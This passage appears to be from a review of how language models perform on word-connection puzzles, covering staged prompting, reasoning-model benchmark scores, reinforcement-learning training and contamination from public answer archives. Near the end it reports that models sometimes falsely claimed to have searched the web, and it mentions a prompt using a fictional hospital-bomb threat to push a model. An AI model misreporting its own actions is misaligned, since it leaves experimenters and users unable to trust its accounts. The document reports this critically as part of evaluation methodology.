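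A second run without hints would have shown how much GPT-4o's score varies between runs. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes such a check. It tests models on puzzles that people had posted, some with hints from the setter. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of 40 hinted puzzles with the hints and 14 without, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 21 of 38 with them and 17 without. On more than 200 puzzles that never had hints, each model's scores on its two runs differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Recent models can evidently use a hint, but these hints were about the puzzle and came before the models answered, so the models didn't have to abandon a guess.

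### Prompts that delay the decision

If models have trouble abandoning a wrong group, it may be easier to stop them from submitting it in the first place. The simplest approach is to ask for a chain of thought, but this doesn't reliably help. Loredo Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4 often did better on harder puzzles with a plain prompt than with chain-of-thought prompting, even when they sampled several chains and took the most common answer.

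Doyle (2024), in *LLMs as Method Actors*, split each guess into stages instead. He tested GPT-4o on 100 Connections puzzles from the summer of 2024, under the usual limit of four mistakes. His "Actor" system works as follows:

1. The model brainstorms in five separate requests. Each request contains one of 24 templates drawn from older puzzles, such as words that can all come before the same word, and asks for groups that fit.
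2. The model goes through these notes and copies out the possible groups, with the reason for each.
3. It picks the strongest group.
4. It decides whether that group is good enough to keep. If not, the system goes back to brainstorming.
5. Once the system has collected five groups, the model compares them and submits one. Later in the game, three are enough.

The prompts also include a fictional scenario in which terrorists have planted a bomb in a children's hospital and only solving the puzzle will defuse it. In an informal comparison, Doyle found that the scenario made the model explore more options and give up less often.

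The prompt for the fourth stage guards against overlap words with a rule that a link that fits five or more words is not worth guessing. On the Christmas board, the model would have to wait until it had placed "candy cane" in another group.

Doyle found that the model was good at proposing groups but poor at judging them, so in a second version, Actor-2, ordinary software makes part of the decision. It holds back each group the model chooses until the model has also chosen a group that shares no words with it, or has chosen the same group three times. While a group is held back, the software sometimes hides its words so that the model has to choose from the others.

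Actor-2 also tries to catch invented connections. After two mistakes, it adds words from solved groups back to the list and rejects any guess that uses one. With eight unsolved words and two of these "moles", four words picked at random would include a mole two-thirds of the time.

Doyle compared these systems with a plain prompt, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and a scripted prompt that included 23 sample groups and a procedure to follow. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

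| Approach | Solved | Solved without a mistake | Solved, of games with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27% | 12% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 41% | 20% | 26% |
| Scripted chain of thought | 56% | 24% | 42% |
| Actor | 78% | 41% | 63% |
| Actor-2 | 86% | 50% | 72% |

The staged systems made fewer mistakes and recovered from them far more often. Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain the better recovery, because the games in the last column should get harder from row to row as better approaches solve the easier puzzles without a mistake.

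But the staged systems may have done better because the templates told GPT-4o what sorts of link to look for, or because they made many more requests per guess, rather than because GPT-4o dropped wrong groups more readily. Doyle didn't test these factors separately. Actor-2, which added the check for overlapping words, gained an extra eight points, but this could be chance, since he ran each approach only once on each puzzle.

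The check can also miss a decoy. The board with the skin types includes the poker group "Bet", "Call", "Check" and "Fold". A decoy made of "Normal", "Standard", "Benchmark" and "Yardstick" shares no words with that group, so Actor-2 would accept and submit both. Only a complete set of four groups would expose the decoy.

Doyle at first required such a set when he adapted the system for the reasoning model o1-preview. If the model took too long to produce one, the system accepted three groups, and eventually two. The system failed on one puzzle with unusually many red herrings, which every other approach solved, and Doyle suspects that the relaxed rule let decoys through. The system solved the puzzle in two of three further runs, so the failure may have been partly chance.

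Many of the remaining failures look more like failures to see a connection than early commitment to a wrong guess. In the 21 puzzles that Actor only partly solved, it found 16 yellow groups, 15 green, 3 blue and no purple. None of the GPT-4o approaches recognised that "med", "music", "sandwich" and "soda" can all follow "club", and no rule about when to submit would have helped them find that word.

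### Written advice for a smaller model

Doyle's software enforced its checks whether or not the model would have made them. Ozdayi and Wadhwa tried giving a model advice instead in *Artifact Distillation* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.5 solve 20 Connections-style puzzles and write reusable notes for a weaker model. If it got a puzzle wrong, they showed it the answer and it wrote new notes. This produced 69 notes, each with a line describing when to use it.

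The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a new puzzle and these one-line descriptions, then chose which notes to receive. In a new request, it received the full text of those notes and solved the puzzle.

One note describes almost exactly how to escape a red herring. It advises the solver to test every group a word could fit before committing to one. If a word fits two groups, the solver should choose the arrangement that lets all sixteen words form valid groups, even if the word must leave a group it seemed to fit. Haiku 4.5 chose this note in 45% of its runs.

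The notes didn't help Haiku 4.5. Over 30 test puzzles with five runs each, it averaged 0.676 without them and 0.666 with them, while Opus 4.5 scored 0.916 unaided. The test is too small to rule out a slight benefit, but the notes closed none of the gap between the two models. On problems about cutting up shapes, notes written in the same way raised Haiku 4.5's score from 0.587 to 0.707, so it can use advice.

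Ozdayi and Wadhwa argue that advice helps only if it adds a step the model would otherwise skip. The most popular note for the word puzzles was to look for a hidden word that goes with all four words, and Haiku 4.5 already did this in 87% of its unaided answers.

That explanation doesn't cover the advice about words with several meanings, because Haiku 4.5 rarely checked for secondary meanings without the notes. The share of answers that did so rose from 6% to 21% with the notes, but accuracy still didn't improve. The model may have looked for a second meaning without finding the one it needed, or found it and kept the original group anyway.

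The results also can't show whether the note about testing every group is useless or whether Haiku 4.5 failed to follow it. Ozdayi and Wadhwa don't report a score for each note, because Haiku 4.5 chose notes to suit the puzzle and the score would partly reflect how hard those puzzles were. The success rates after a right or wrong first guess also partly reflect puzzle difficulty. A simple way to test the note would be to give it to the model in a random half of the runs on every puzzle, then check whether the answers try the alternative groups.

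## How reasoning models changed the scores

Written advice did not improve Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, but scores rose steeply once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. On the same 436 puzzles in Lech Mazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, GPT-4o scored 27.9, o1-preview 87.1 and o1 90.7. OpenAI released these versions of the three models between September and December 2024, so gradual progress in language models can't explain the gap.

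### One maintainer and one attempt per puzzle

Mazur, who posts as LechMazur, runs the benchmark alone. His first results covered 267 puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo led with a score of 31.0, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2.

The software index Ecosyste.ms keeps an April 2025 copy of the benchmark's page, which describes the method. Mazur uses three prompts, none tuned for language models, and shows the puzzles in both capital and lower-case letters. A model gets one attempt at all four groups and no hints. Using several prompts is sensible because GPT-4's score changed substantially with the prompt in the OCW experiments.

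Mazur's scores include partial credit for incomplete solutions, so they are not the share of puzzles solved. In the test by Samadarshi and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 15% of the games and found 37% of the groups. Mazur's score for a later version of the model, 27.9, falls between those two figures.

Nobody has peer-reviewed the benchmark, and Mazur doesn't publish margins of error. With 436 puzzles, chance alone could move a score by a few points, which is enough to reorder many of the models without reasoning but far too little to explain a gap of 60. Mazur also lists his own unpublished system, which combines several models in a dialogue over many turns. It scored 37.8, ahead of every individual model without reasoning but behind o1-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which scored 42.2.

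### Extra words that belong to no group

By early 2025, o1 was scoring close to the maximum. Mazur also saw a weakness in the rules, because a solver who knows three of the categories can get the fourth by elimination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably solved many groups this way in the test by Samadarshi and colleagues.

In February 2025 he therefore introduced Extended Connections, which adds up to four words to each puzzle. The solver still has to find four groups of four, but some words now stay unused. With four extra words, the board has 4,845 possible groups of four instead of 1,820, and the number of possible answers rises from about 2.6 million to 12.7 billion:

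C(20,16) × 2,627,625 = 4,845 × 2,627,625 ≈ 12.7 billion

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the sixteen words. After three correct groups, eight words remain, so there are 70 ways to choose the last four.

The change also lets a solver get exactly three groups right, which is impossible on an ordinary board. The solver can now replace a correct word with an extra one and spoil only that group.

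| Model | Original puzzles | Extended puzzles, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.7 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.4 | 38.6 |
| o1-mini | 42.2 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 27.9 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.3 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.0 | 15.1 |

All six models did worse on the extended puzzles, and o1 lost the smallest share of its score (22%, compared with 38% for Llama). The extra words may not be the only reason for the drop. Mazur had also enlarged the collection from 436 to 651 puzzles by the time of this table, and he notes that the earliest Connections puzzles were easier.

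Mazur checks that none of the added words fits any category in the puzzle, so they differ from the red herrings that Wyna Liu plants. A good score on the extended version therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at resisting deliberate traps.

An extra word that passes that check can still strengthen a decoy. On the board with the skin types, "Typical" would pass because it is neither a type of skin nor a measure, but it would complete the false "status quo" group with "Normal", "Standard" and "Benchmark".

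Extra words also weaken the best clue that a tempting group is wrong, which is that it leaves words that fit no other group. On an extended board, "Dry", "Oily" and "Combination" might be extra words. The solver can still notice that only two or three good groups are left, but that takes a wider search than counting leftover words.

### The same model with more or less reasoning

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since their training may differ in many other ways. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer pair, because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model. R1 scored more than twice as high as V3 on the extended puzzles.

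Some models can also run at several levels of effort, which allows an even closer comparison. The table combines Mazur's results from April and December 2025. He kept adding puzzles, so comparing scores within a row is fairer than comparing them down a column.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, April | 19.2 (none) | 33.6 |
| Grok 3 Mini, April | 26.0 (low) | 30.9 (high) |
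| o3-mini, April | 53.6 (medium) | 61.4 (high) |
| GPT-5.2, December | 27.5 (none) | 89.3 (highest) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, December | 25.8 (none) | 93.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December | 61.3 (none) | 63.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored 67.9 at low reasoning effort, which accounted for about two thirds of its total gain from reasoning. Without reasoning, it did only slightly better than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 25.2. Nearly all of the improvement in OpenAI's models therefore came from reasoning before answering.

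Claude models show almost the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3, a far bigger difference than the 2.5 points Opus 4.5 gained when Mazur turned reasoning on. The models differ in size, so the difference may reflect broader knowledge, but the label "without reasoning" may also be misleading. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which tested models on new Connections puzzles, found that many models wrote extremely long answers to word puzzles even with their thinking mode off, running through all the common kinds of category. This was especially true of hybrid models, which can work with or without that mode.

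If Opus 4.5 did the same, it reasoned at both of Mazur's settings, but in different places. Counting the words it wrote at each setting would show whether it did. Either way, Opus 4.5's score of 63.8 is well below GPT-5.2's 89.3 and the 96.8 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which led in December, so having a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee a high score.

A reasoning model also needs a high enough output limit to finish. An early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 18.6 on the original puzzles, slightly below the 20.0 of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mazur noted that the thinking model sometimes reached its output limit. A later version of the thinking model scored 37.0.

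By mid-2026 the top scores were close together. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had moved into first place in a table named "NYT Connections Older Models", with 92.7 to Sherlock Think Alpha's 92.5. The name suggests that newer models are listed separately. A lead of 0.2 amounts to one or two puzzles, so it is very weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is the better solver.

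### Results beside human players

Mazur's usual scores can't be compared with the success rates of Times players, who get feedback and are allowed several mistakes. He therefore had nine models play ordinary Connections turn by turn, with the game's feedback and a limit of four mistakes. He took the human figures from a Reddit user's analysis of the newspaper's data for December 2024 to February 2025.

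The average player solved about 71% of the puzzles. The rate ranged from 39% on the hardest day to 98% on the easiest. DeepSeek R1 came closest to the average player. The best human players won every game, and o1 won 98.9% of its games, which is one loss if it played each of the 90 puzzles from those months once.

Mazur expects people who choose to play Connections to be better at it than the general population. o1's result therefore shows that it had become better than ordinary enthusiasts at the standard game.

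It may also show that o1 could recover from a wrong guess. Because partial credit can only raise a score, its 90.7 in the single-attempt test means it failed to complete at least 9% of those puzzles. With feedback, it lost only about 1%. However, the puzzles were different, and a model that plays turn by turn can start with its safest group and then face a smaller board. Mazur suggests comparing o1 with the best players by how many mistakes each makes. The guess after each mistake would be even more useful for studying fixation.

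The European laboratory Ingram tested GPT-5 and other models on *Only Connect* in August 2025. According to Shubham, in *Lateral thinking in LLMs*, the models gave more correct answers the longer they reasoned, though Ingram mostly ranked the models and didn't clearly compare them with an average person. The pattern agrees with Mazur's, but *Only Connect* also has rounds in which the clues are already grouped and the team only has to name the link. An overall improvement could come from those rounds, so it isn't direct evidence that longer reasoning helps on walls.

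### Training a model on an association game

Reinforcement learning made these models better at long reasoning in general. Training on word association in particular might help even more with Connections.

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Codenames, a board game in which one player gives a one-word clue and teammates guess which words on the board it refers to. A good clue points to several target words and no others. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

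The researchers simplified the game to two sets of words, the targets and the non-targets, each with between two and six words. They trained three versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model practised giving clues and guessing from them. The reward for a guess was

reward = (targets found ÷ all targets) − (non-targets chosen ÷ all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board ÷ all guesses)

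A model that picked three of four targets and one of four non-targets would earn 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. To reward a clue, the researchers gave it to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored that model's guesses in the same way. An answer that broke the format rules, such as a clue already on the board, earned −1.

Training went from easy boards to hard ones. On the easiest boards, all the targets were common words for one topic, such as "tide" and "wave" for "ocean". On the hardest, half the targets were rare words for the targets' topic, and the other half were common words for the non-targets' topic. A model that sorted by obvious similarity would mistake the second half for non-targets, much as a solver puts an overlap word in the wrong group.

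Deshpande and colleagues then tested the models on Connections and on problems of the kind that Mednick devised.

| Model | Connections solved, before and after | Mednick-type problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.50%, 11.66% | 5.54%, 5.90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.91%, 27.61% | 11.44%, 12.55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.77%, 47.24% | 34.32%, 35.06% |

The gains didn't carry over to the task that most resembled the training. The Connections percentages are consistent with a set of 652 puzzles, so after training the smallest model solved one more puzzle, the middle one 15 fewer and the largest 23 fewer. The researchers describe the results on the Mednick-type problems as an improvement for every model. But those percentages are consistent with a set of 271, which makes the gains one, three and two problems, differences that chance could easily produce.

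Mathematics scores changed more. The smallest model went from 13 to 17 correct answers on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, while the largest fell from 24 to 20. Deshpande and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an unrelated game, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning or the reasoning format, rather than practice with associations, might have caused the changes.

They blame the largest model's decline on overthinking. After training, the model reasoned for much longer on Connections and broke the puzzle's rules more often, usually by putting one word in two groups. They counted 17 such violations, compared with 7 before training. With thinking switched off, the trained and untrained versions both solved 27.30% of the puzzles.

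That last result is good evidence that training had affected the model's reasoning rather than the links it could spot immediately. But the violations explain less than the researchers claim. Even if each of the ten additional violations made the model fail a puzzle it would otherwise have solved, 13 of the 23 lost puzzles would remain unexplained.

The training game, Codenames, may have left out what Connections most requires, which is choosing each group so that the remaining words also form groups. A Codenames guess picks out only one set of words, so a model can earn the full reward without accounting for how the rest of the board could be grouped. Deshpande and colleagues similarly suggest that training with fewer constraints might explain the broken rules.

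A developer could also train a model on Connections itself. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a collection that pairs each board with its solution in a column named "reward_model", ready for reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model which kinds of category are common, as practice seems to teach regular players. A rise in its score would then be weaker evidence of better reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

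### More candidates, more checking or more knowledge

A longer chain of thought could help a model by giving it room to propose more groups, check a group against the other words on the board, or retrieve a link it missed at first. Models released later may also score higher simply because they contain more knowledge.

New facts can't explain the gains within a single model. GPT-5.2 presumably uses the same trained network at every level of effort, yet its score more than tripled. Allowing the untrained Qwen3 8B to think raised the share of puzzles it solved from 27.3% to 50.8%. Llama 3.1 405B, which has about fifty times as many parameters, solved 11% of the games set by Samadarshi and colleagues, even though their prompt asked for an explanation of each category. The prompts and puzzles differed, and Qwen3 is the newer model, but the much smaller model is unlikely to have done better because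 it knew more about the world.

GPT-4.5's score suggests that knowledge still matters. OpenAI made the model unusually large and didn't train it to reason before answering. It scored 34.2 on the extended puzzles in April 2025, ahead of GPT-4o at 25.2 and level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

The effort comparisons also don't rule out missing links as the cause of the earlier failures. A model may have learned the phrases "club soda" and "club sandwich" but fail to retrieve "club" when "soda" and "sandwich" appear on a crowded board. With extra reasoning steps, it could find "club" by trying one word after another in front of them.

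A researcher could measure this by running the naming test from the discussion of missing knowledge with reasoning off and then on. If the model named many more links with reasoning on, part of the rise in scores would come from finding links rather than from giving up decoys. If it named links equally well at both settings but sorted the full board much better with reasoning on, the improvement would come from how it handled the competing groups.

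The effects of proposing more groups and of checking them are harder to separate. In a single attempt, the game gives no feedback to rule out bad groups, so extra candidates help only if the model can tell which to keep. Doyle's staged prompts raised GPT-4o's success by organising both steps for it. In Mazur's extended puzzles, checking for leftover words is less informative because they no longer prove a mistake. The best models still score above 90 on these puzzles, so they must be doing more than moving words around until none is left over, and are probably recognising most of the real groups.

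Ozdayi and Wadhwa had Claude Opus 4.5 write notes for Haiku 4.5, in which it described both steps. The notes didn't raise Haiku's average score, so a model's ability to state a procedure is poor evidence that the procedure makes it succeed.

The models' reasoning should be better evidence. The *FlagEval Findings Report* describes models listing one kind of category after another, which is a search for candidates. Deshpande and colleagues found cases where longer reasoning ended with the same word in two groups, which is a failure to check the answer. Neither study counts how often a model names a decoy and then drops it.

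Such a count would have to start from boards whose decoys people had already identified. For each board, a reader would record whether the model mentioned the decoy, whether it gave the decoy up, and what it wrote just before doing so. If the model had noticed that there were three skin types but no fourth, it likely gave up the decoy because it checked the group. Having more candidates to choose from would be the likely reason if the model had happened to find a better group for "Normal" while listing categories.

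*Wrong and More Confident* showed, using an economics exam, that a model can follow a red herring through a complete and coherent argument, so readers couldn't rely on signs of confusion to find the failures.

Even a strong reasoning model sometimes submits a false group. Smith, writing in Mind Matters (2025), gave several models, including o1, the board of January 6, 2025. Its words divide into proverbially easy things ("ABC", "breeze", "picnic", "pie"), ways to breathe hard ("gasp", "heave", "pant", "puff"), synonyms for "all-inclusive" ("blanket", "broad", "general", "umbrella") and words for the backside without their last letter ("ars", "boot", "but", "rum").

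Futurism reports that o1 grouped "boot", "umbrella", "blanket" and "pant" as clothing or accessories. Those words come from three of the four real groups, so the only group o1 could still have gotten right in that answer was the one for easy things. When Smith repeated the exercise, o1 grouped "breeze", "puff", "broad" and "picnic" as types of movement or air.

Both groups look like decoys, but o1 didn't repeat either. A solver fixated on one idea would probably return to it, whereas o1 produced a different and even weaker group the second time. It may have missed the backside words, which depend on spelling, and then filled the gaps with whatever seemed to fit. A single puzzle can't establish that, but asking o1 what "ars", "boot", "but" and "rum" have in common would have been an easy check.

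## Public answer archives and contaminated scores

A model can solve a connection puzzle without working it out if its training data included the puzzle and its answer. Researchers call this contamination, and the risk is high here because most experiments use boards that first appeared in a newspaper or on a television show.

### How a puzzle reaches the training data

The answer to a Connections puzzle becomes public on the day the puzzle appears, because the game reveals each theme to any player who finds the group, and archives then preserve it. Todd and colleagues took their 250 puzzles from a public online archive, and Samadarshi and colleagues took 441 from a website that lists the answers. Fans of *Only Connect* maintain the Only Connect Database, the main source of the walls in OCW.

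Research adds more public copies of the answers. OCW's data file gives the connection for each of its 2,472 groups, and the collection on Hugging Face pairs each Times board with its solution. Papers quote answers too. For example, the paper by Todd and colleagues prints the group "sea", "sister", "sin" and "wonder" with its theme, things that come in sevens. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) used the same group in the prompt for its own Connections questions.

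A published answer affects a score only if a developer collects the page before training and the model learns the answer well enough to recall it. None of these studies measured how long that takes. Only the first step has a known duration, which is less than a day.

The number of copies of a puzzle online probably matters as well. White and colleagues cite evidence from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Models do far worse on contest problems published after their training cutoff, the date their training data ends. On earlier problems, their success closely follows how often the problem appears on GitHub, where programmers share code. A Connections board repeated on many websites may likewise be easier for a model to recall than one in a single archive.

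Reading old puzzles can also help a model more legitimately, by teaching it patterns that apply to new boards. It may learn, as regular players do, that the Times likes groups of words that follow "fire". White and colleagues call this task contamination and note that researchers usually accept it, as when a model is trained on one year's mathematics contest and tested on the next year's. Remembering the groups on a particular board, by contrast, is little help with a new puzzle.

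### Models older than the game

OpenAI gave April 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo, about six weeks before the first Connections puzzle, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was an older model. Todd and colleagues therefore concluded that neither model had been trained on the game's puzzles.

Outsiders can't check a model's stated training cutoff, and it may describe only the main body of training data. Developers keep adjusting the model after that stage, often with newer material.

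Todd and colleagues could have made a stronger check by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's scores on older and newer puzzles. The version they tested has "1106" in its name, for November 6, 2023. By then the Times had published 148 of their 250 puzzles. The other 102 did not yet exist, so the model can't have learned them, whatever its true cutoff was. If it had done equally well on both sets, the argument would no longer have depended on OpenAI's statement.

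This defence is also weaker for newer models. The newest of the 250 puzzles came out almost ten months after GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff, but a model trained in 2025 could have all of them in its training data. A researcher who reuses the dataset with a newer model has to argue again that the scores aren't contaminated.

### Low scores and compressed files

Alavi Naeini and colleagues could not use a training cutoff to rule out contamination, because their walls were older than the models. The walls come from the first fifteen series of *Only Connect*, and the eighteenth ended in March 2023, the same month as the GPT-4 version they tested. They acknowledged that the walls were publicly available as text and might be in the training data, but thought this unlikely because the models scored so badly.

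Scores that low make it implausible that GPT-4 could recall many of the walls, but the walls could still have been in its training data. A model can't always reproduce pages it was trained on, so a low score is better evidence against recall than against contamination.

GPT-4 also rarely matched the official wording of the connections in the naming task, which further supports their case. Although exact matching is a strict way to test understanding, it is a reasonable way to test memory, since a model that remembered the fan site would tend to repeat its wording.

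The argument from low scores no longer applies once scores rise. If a later model solved most of the walls, it might have become good at solving them or it might have learned the answers, and readers could not tell which from its total score.

Alavi Naeini and colleagues also distributed OCW in a compressed format, which is harder for web scrapers to read and so can keep the dataset from becoming another readable copy. The fan site is unaffected, however, and anyone who downloads the file can unpack it and post the contents. The paper also prints several complete walls.

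OCW-Randomized mixes groups from different walls but keeps each group of four intact, so a model that had memorised the groups could still find them.

### Newer puzzles

Mazur deals with the problem by scoring the newest 100 puzzles separately. At one puzzle a day, they cover a little over three months. All 100 are new to a model whose training cutoff is further back than that, but a model with a more recent cutoff may have been trained on some of them.

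A model might score lower on the newest puzzles because it remembered some of the old ones, or because the puzzles have become harder. Mazur notes that the earliest were easier. The difference could also be due to chance, since the margin of error for a model that solves 90 out of 100 puzzles is about six percentage points either way.

White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the whole LiveBench benchmark each month and to keep each new batch of questions private for a month. Its Connections task had 50 questions based on Times puzzles: 20 with the full sixteen words, 15 with twelve and 15 with eight. The score is the share of groups the model gets right.

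The plan left the Connections questions in place longer than the monthly schedule might suggest. White and colleagues update the oldest and easiest tasks first, and their first two updates changed only mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning. Average scores fell by about 1.2% between the original questions and the second update, which they took as a sign that the benchmark was getting harder. Removing questions that models had memorised would also lower the average, so the fall is ambiguous in the same way as a low score on Mazur's newest 100.

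Keeping a batch private also works less well for newspaper puzzles than for unpublished questions. LiveBench can withhold its own copy, but the Times has already released the board, and archives have the answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* points out that a puzzle may be online at least a couple of weeks before LiveBench adopts it.

High scores on LiveBench led the FlagEval team to ask whether models had already seen the puzzles or had become good enough to solve nearly all of them. To test this, the team collected 31 Connections puzzles published from May 1, 2025 onwards, reused LiveBench's prompt, and ran most models four times on each puzzle. The percentages are consistent with counting whole puzzles solved.

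| Model | Date of version or release, 2025 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | March 24 | 5.6% |
| o4-mini | April 16 | 84.7% |
| o3 | April 16 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | August | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one run | November | 96.8% |

The o3 result is the most useful because that version of the model is two weeks older than the earliest puzzle and can't have memorised any of the puzzles. It solved them in 113 of 124 attempts, so a reasoning model can score above 90% on boards it has never seen. Memory may have raised scores on older puzzles, but a high score is possible without it.

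GPT-5 came out after the puzzles, so it could have memorized the answers. But it solved only 8.1% at minimal reasoning effort, which makes memorization less likely. A model that had memorized the answers should have been able to give many of them without much reasoning, although a long chain of thought might help it retrieve answers it had only partly memorized.

Some of the team's text problems had been online for months by the time Gemini 3 Pro appeared. The team warned of possible contamination, ran the model once and decided to stop updating the text part of its evaluation. Collecting new puzzles takes work, and each new model is more likely to have seen them in training. With only 31 puzzles, each one is also worth about three percentage points.

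Shreyas Kapur kept a private set of *Only Connect* questions, so developers can't find them in a published dataset. But other researchers can't check how hard the questions are or whether the grading is fair. Keeping a set private also protects only new questions, since fans may already have posted the answers to any that appeared on television. And testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

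### What memory does to a test of fixation

For most purposes, contamination only makes a score too high, but in a test of fixation it can also remove the problem the solver is supposed to overcome. On the board with the skin types, a model that remembers "Normal", "Dry", "Oily" and "Combination" as a group never has to give up the "status quo" idea, so its correct answer can't show whether it would have escaped the decoy.

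The best-known red herrings are probably the worst ones to reuse, because papers have printed the puzzles and explained the traps. Examples include the skin-type board, the Christmas board and the wall with "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro". A model trained on such a paper could name the decoy, reject it and give the reason, all from memory, and its chain of thought would look like a successful search.

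Memorisation would also distort the comparisons researchers use to measure the effect of red herrings. A model that had memorised every group in OCW would do well on both the original and the mixed walls. The gap between its scores would nearly disappear, so the model would look immune to red herrings when it might only be recalling the answers.

When an experiment removes a red herring by changing a single word, such as "Normal" to "Sensitive", a model that remembers the original board gets more help from memory on the original than on the edited version. That difference could cancel out the benefit of removing the red herring, so the experiment would find little or no effect.

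Learning old answers might even cause fixation. "Gala" appears on three different walls in OCW, once as an apple, once as a word that follows "swimming" and once as a word that precedes "night". A model that had learned only the wall with the apples might look for apples on the other two, much as Wiley's baseball fans kept thinking of baseball.

Merino and colleagues used old Times groups as decoys on some boards, which could test whether memory of past puzzles misleads a model. If a model chose the borrowed decoys more often than equally plausible invented ones, its memory of the old puzzles would be a likely cause. Testing a model with a training cutoff before those puzzles would show how tempting the same decoys are without that memory.

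### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

If a model remembers old answers, its score should fall on puzzles published after its training cutoff. But that fall is hard to separate from the effect of changes in the puzzles.

Suppose a researcher tests two models on 400 puzzles, 200 from before model A's cutoff and 200 from after it. Model B has a later cutoff, so its training data could include all 400. Both models get one attempt per puzzle, with the words shuffled and web search turned off. The researcher calls a puzzle easier if at least 70% of human players solved it, and harder otherwise. The earlier set has 140 easier puzzles and 60 harder ones, while the later set has 100 of each. All these numbers are invented.

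| Share of puzzles solved | Before A's cutoff | After A's cutoff | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, all puzzles | 81% | 66% | 15 |
| Model B, all puzzles | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Model A, easier puzzles | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Model B, easier puzzles | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Model A, harder puzzles | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| Model B, harder puzzles | 85% | 85% | 0 |

Model A's score falls by 15 points. Model B also does slightly worse on the later puzzles, though it had the chance to read those too, so its fall gives an estimate of how much harder they are. Subtracting it leaves

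15 − 2 = 13 points

This still overstates the role of memory, because difficulty affects A more than B. On the earlier puzzles, A's solve rate is 30 points lower on the harder ones than on the easier ones, and B's is 10 points lower. The later set has more hard puzzles, so A's score would fall more than B's even if neither model remembered anything.

The human solve rates make it possible to compare similar puzzles. A's fall exceeds B's by 6 points on the easier puzzles and 12 on the harder ones. Giving the two kinds equal weight, the adjusted difference is

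(6 + 12) ÷ 2 = 9 points

The other 4 points came from the larger share of hard puzzles. If the remaining 9 were reliable, they would suggest that A had memorised some answers, but with this many puzzles the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way, so they could be due to chance. Halving the margin would require four times as many puzzles, or 800 on each side of the cutoff, and the Times takes more than two years to publish 800.

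The most convincing sign of memorisation would be a fall that starts at A's cutoff, is well beyond the margin of error, and appears in both easier and harder puzzles. The researcher could repeat the calculation with a false cutoff six months earlier. A similar fall there would point to a change in the puzzles themselves. If memory is responsible, A should also do better on old puzzles with many copies online than on equally hard ones with few, as models do with Codeforces problems.

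Finding no extra fall in model A's scores would be reassuring only if the stated cutoff is correct and model B is a fair comparison. A model that solves nearly every puzzle may show little change in score even if the puzzles get harder. B may also remember the older puzzles better, because more copies of them existed by the time it was trained. Part of B's fall would then come from memory, and subtracting it from A's fall would hide some of the effect of A's memory. Adding a third model, trained before any of the puzzles were published, would help because its scores could change with difficulty but not with recall.

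Human solve rates are an imperfect guide as well. Players may improve with practice, so a puzzle that 70% solve this year could be harder than one that 70% solved two years ago. A group can also be easy for people and hard for a model, or the reverse.

A researcher who suspects that a model has memorized a particular board can test it more directly. For the board with the "digs" group, the researcher could show the model only "likes", "insults" and "apartment" and ask for the fourth word from the puzzle. Many words besides "shovels" would fit, so if the model answers "shovels" much more often than a similar model with an earlier training cutoff, it has probably memorized the board.

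### Models that can search the web

All these comparisons assume that the model works from what it has already learned. A model with web search can look up the answer during the test, even if the puzzle came out that morning. It could also pass the before-and-after test, because new answers are as easy to look up as old ones, so its score need not fall at the cutoff. White and colleagues say LiveBench might need to change its policies to account for models that search while answering.

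A model's own account is not reliable evidence of whether it searched the web. The FlagEval team found that models sometimes claimed to have searched during ordinary requests when they hadn't. On a set of short wordplay puzzles, an automated check found such claims in 4.1% of the reasoning summaries from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimenter therefore has to turn search off or record the pages the model opens.
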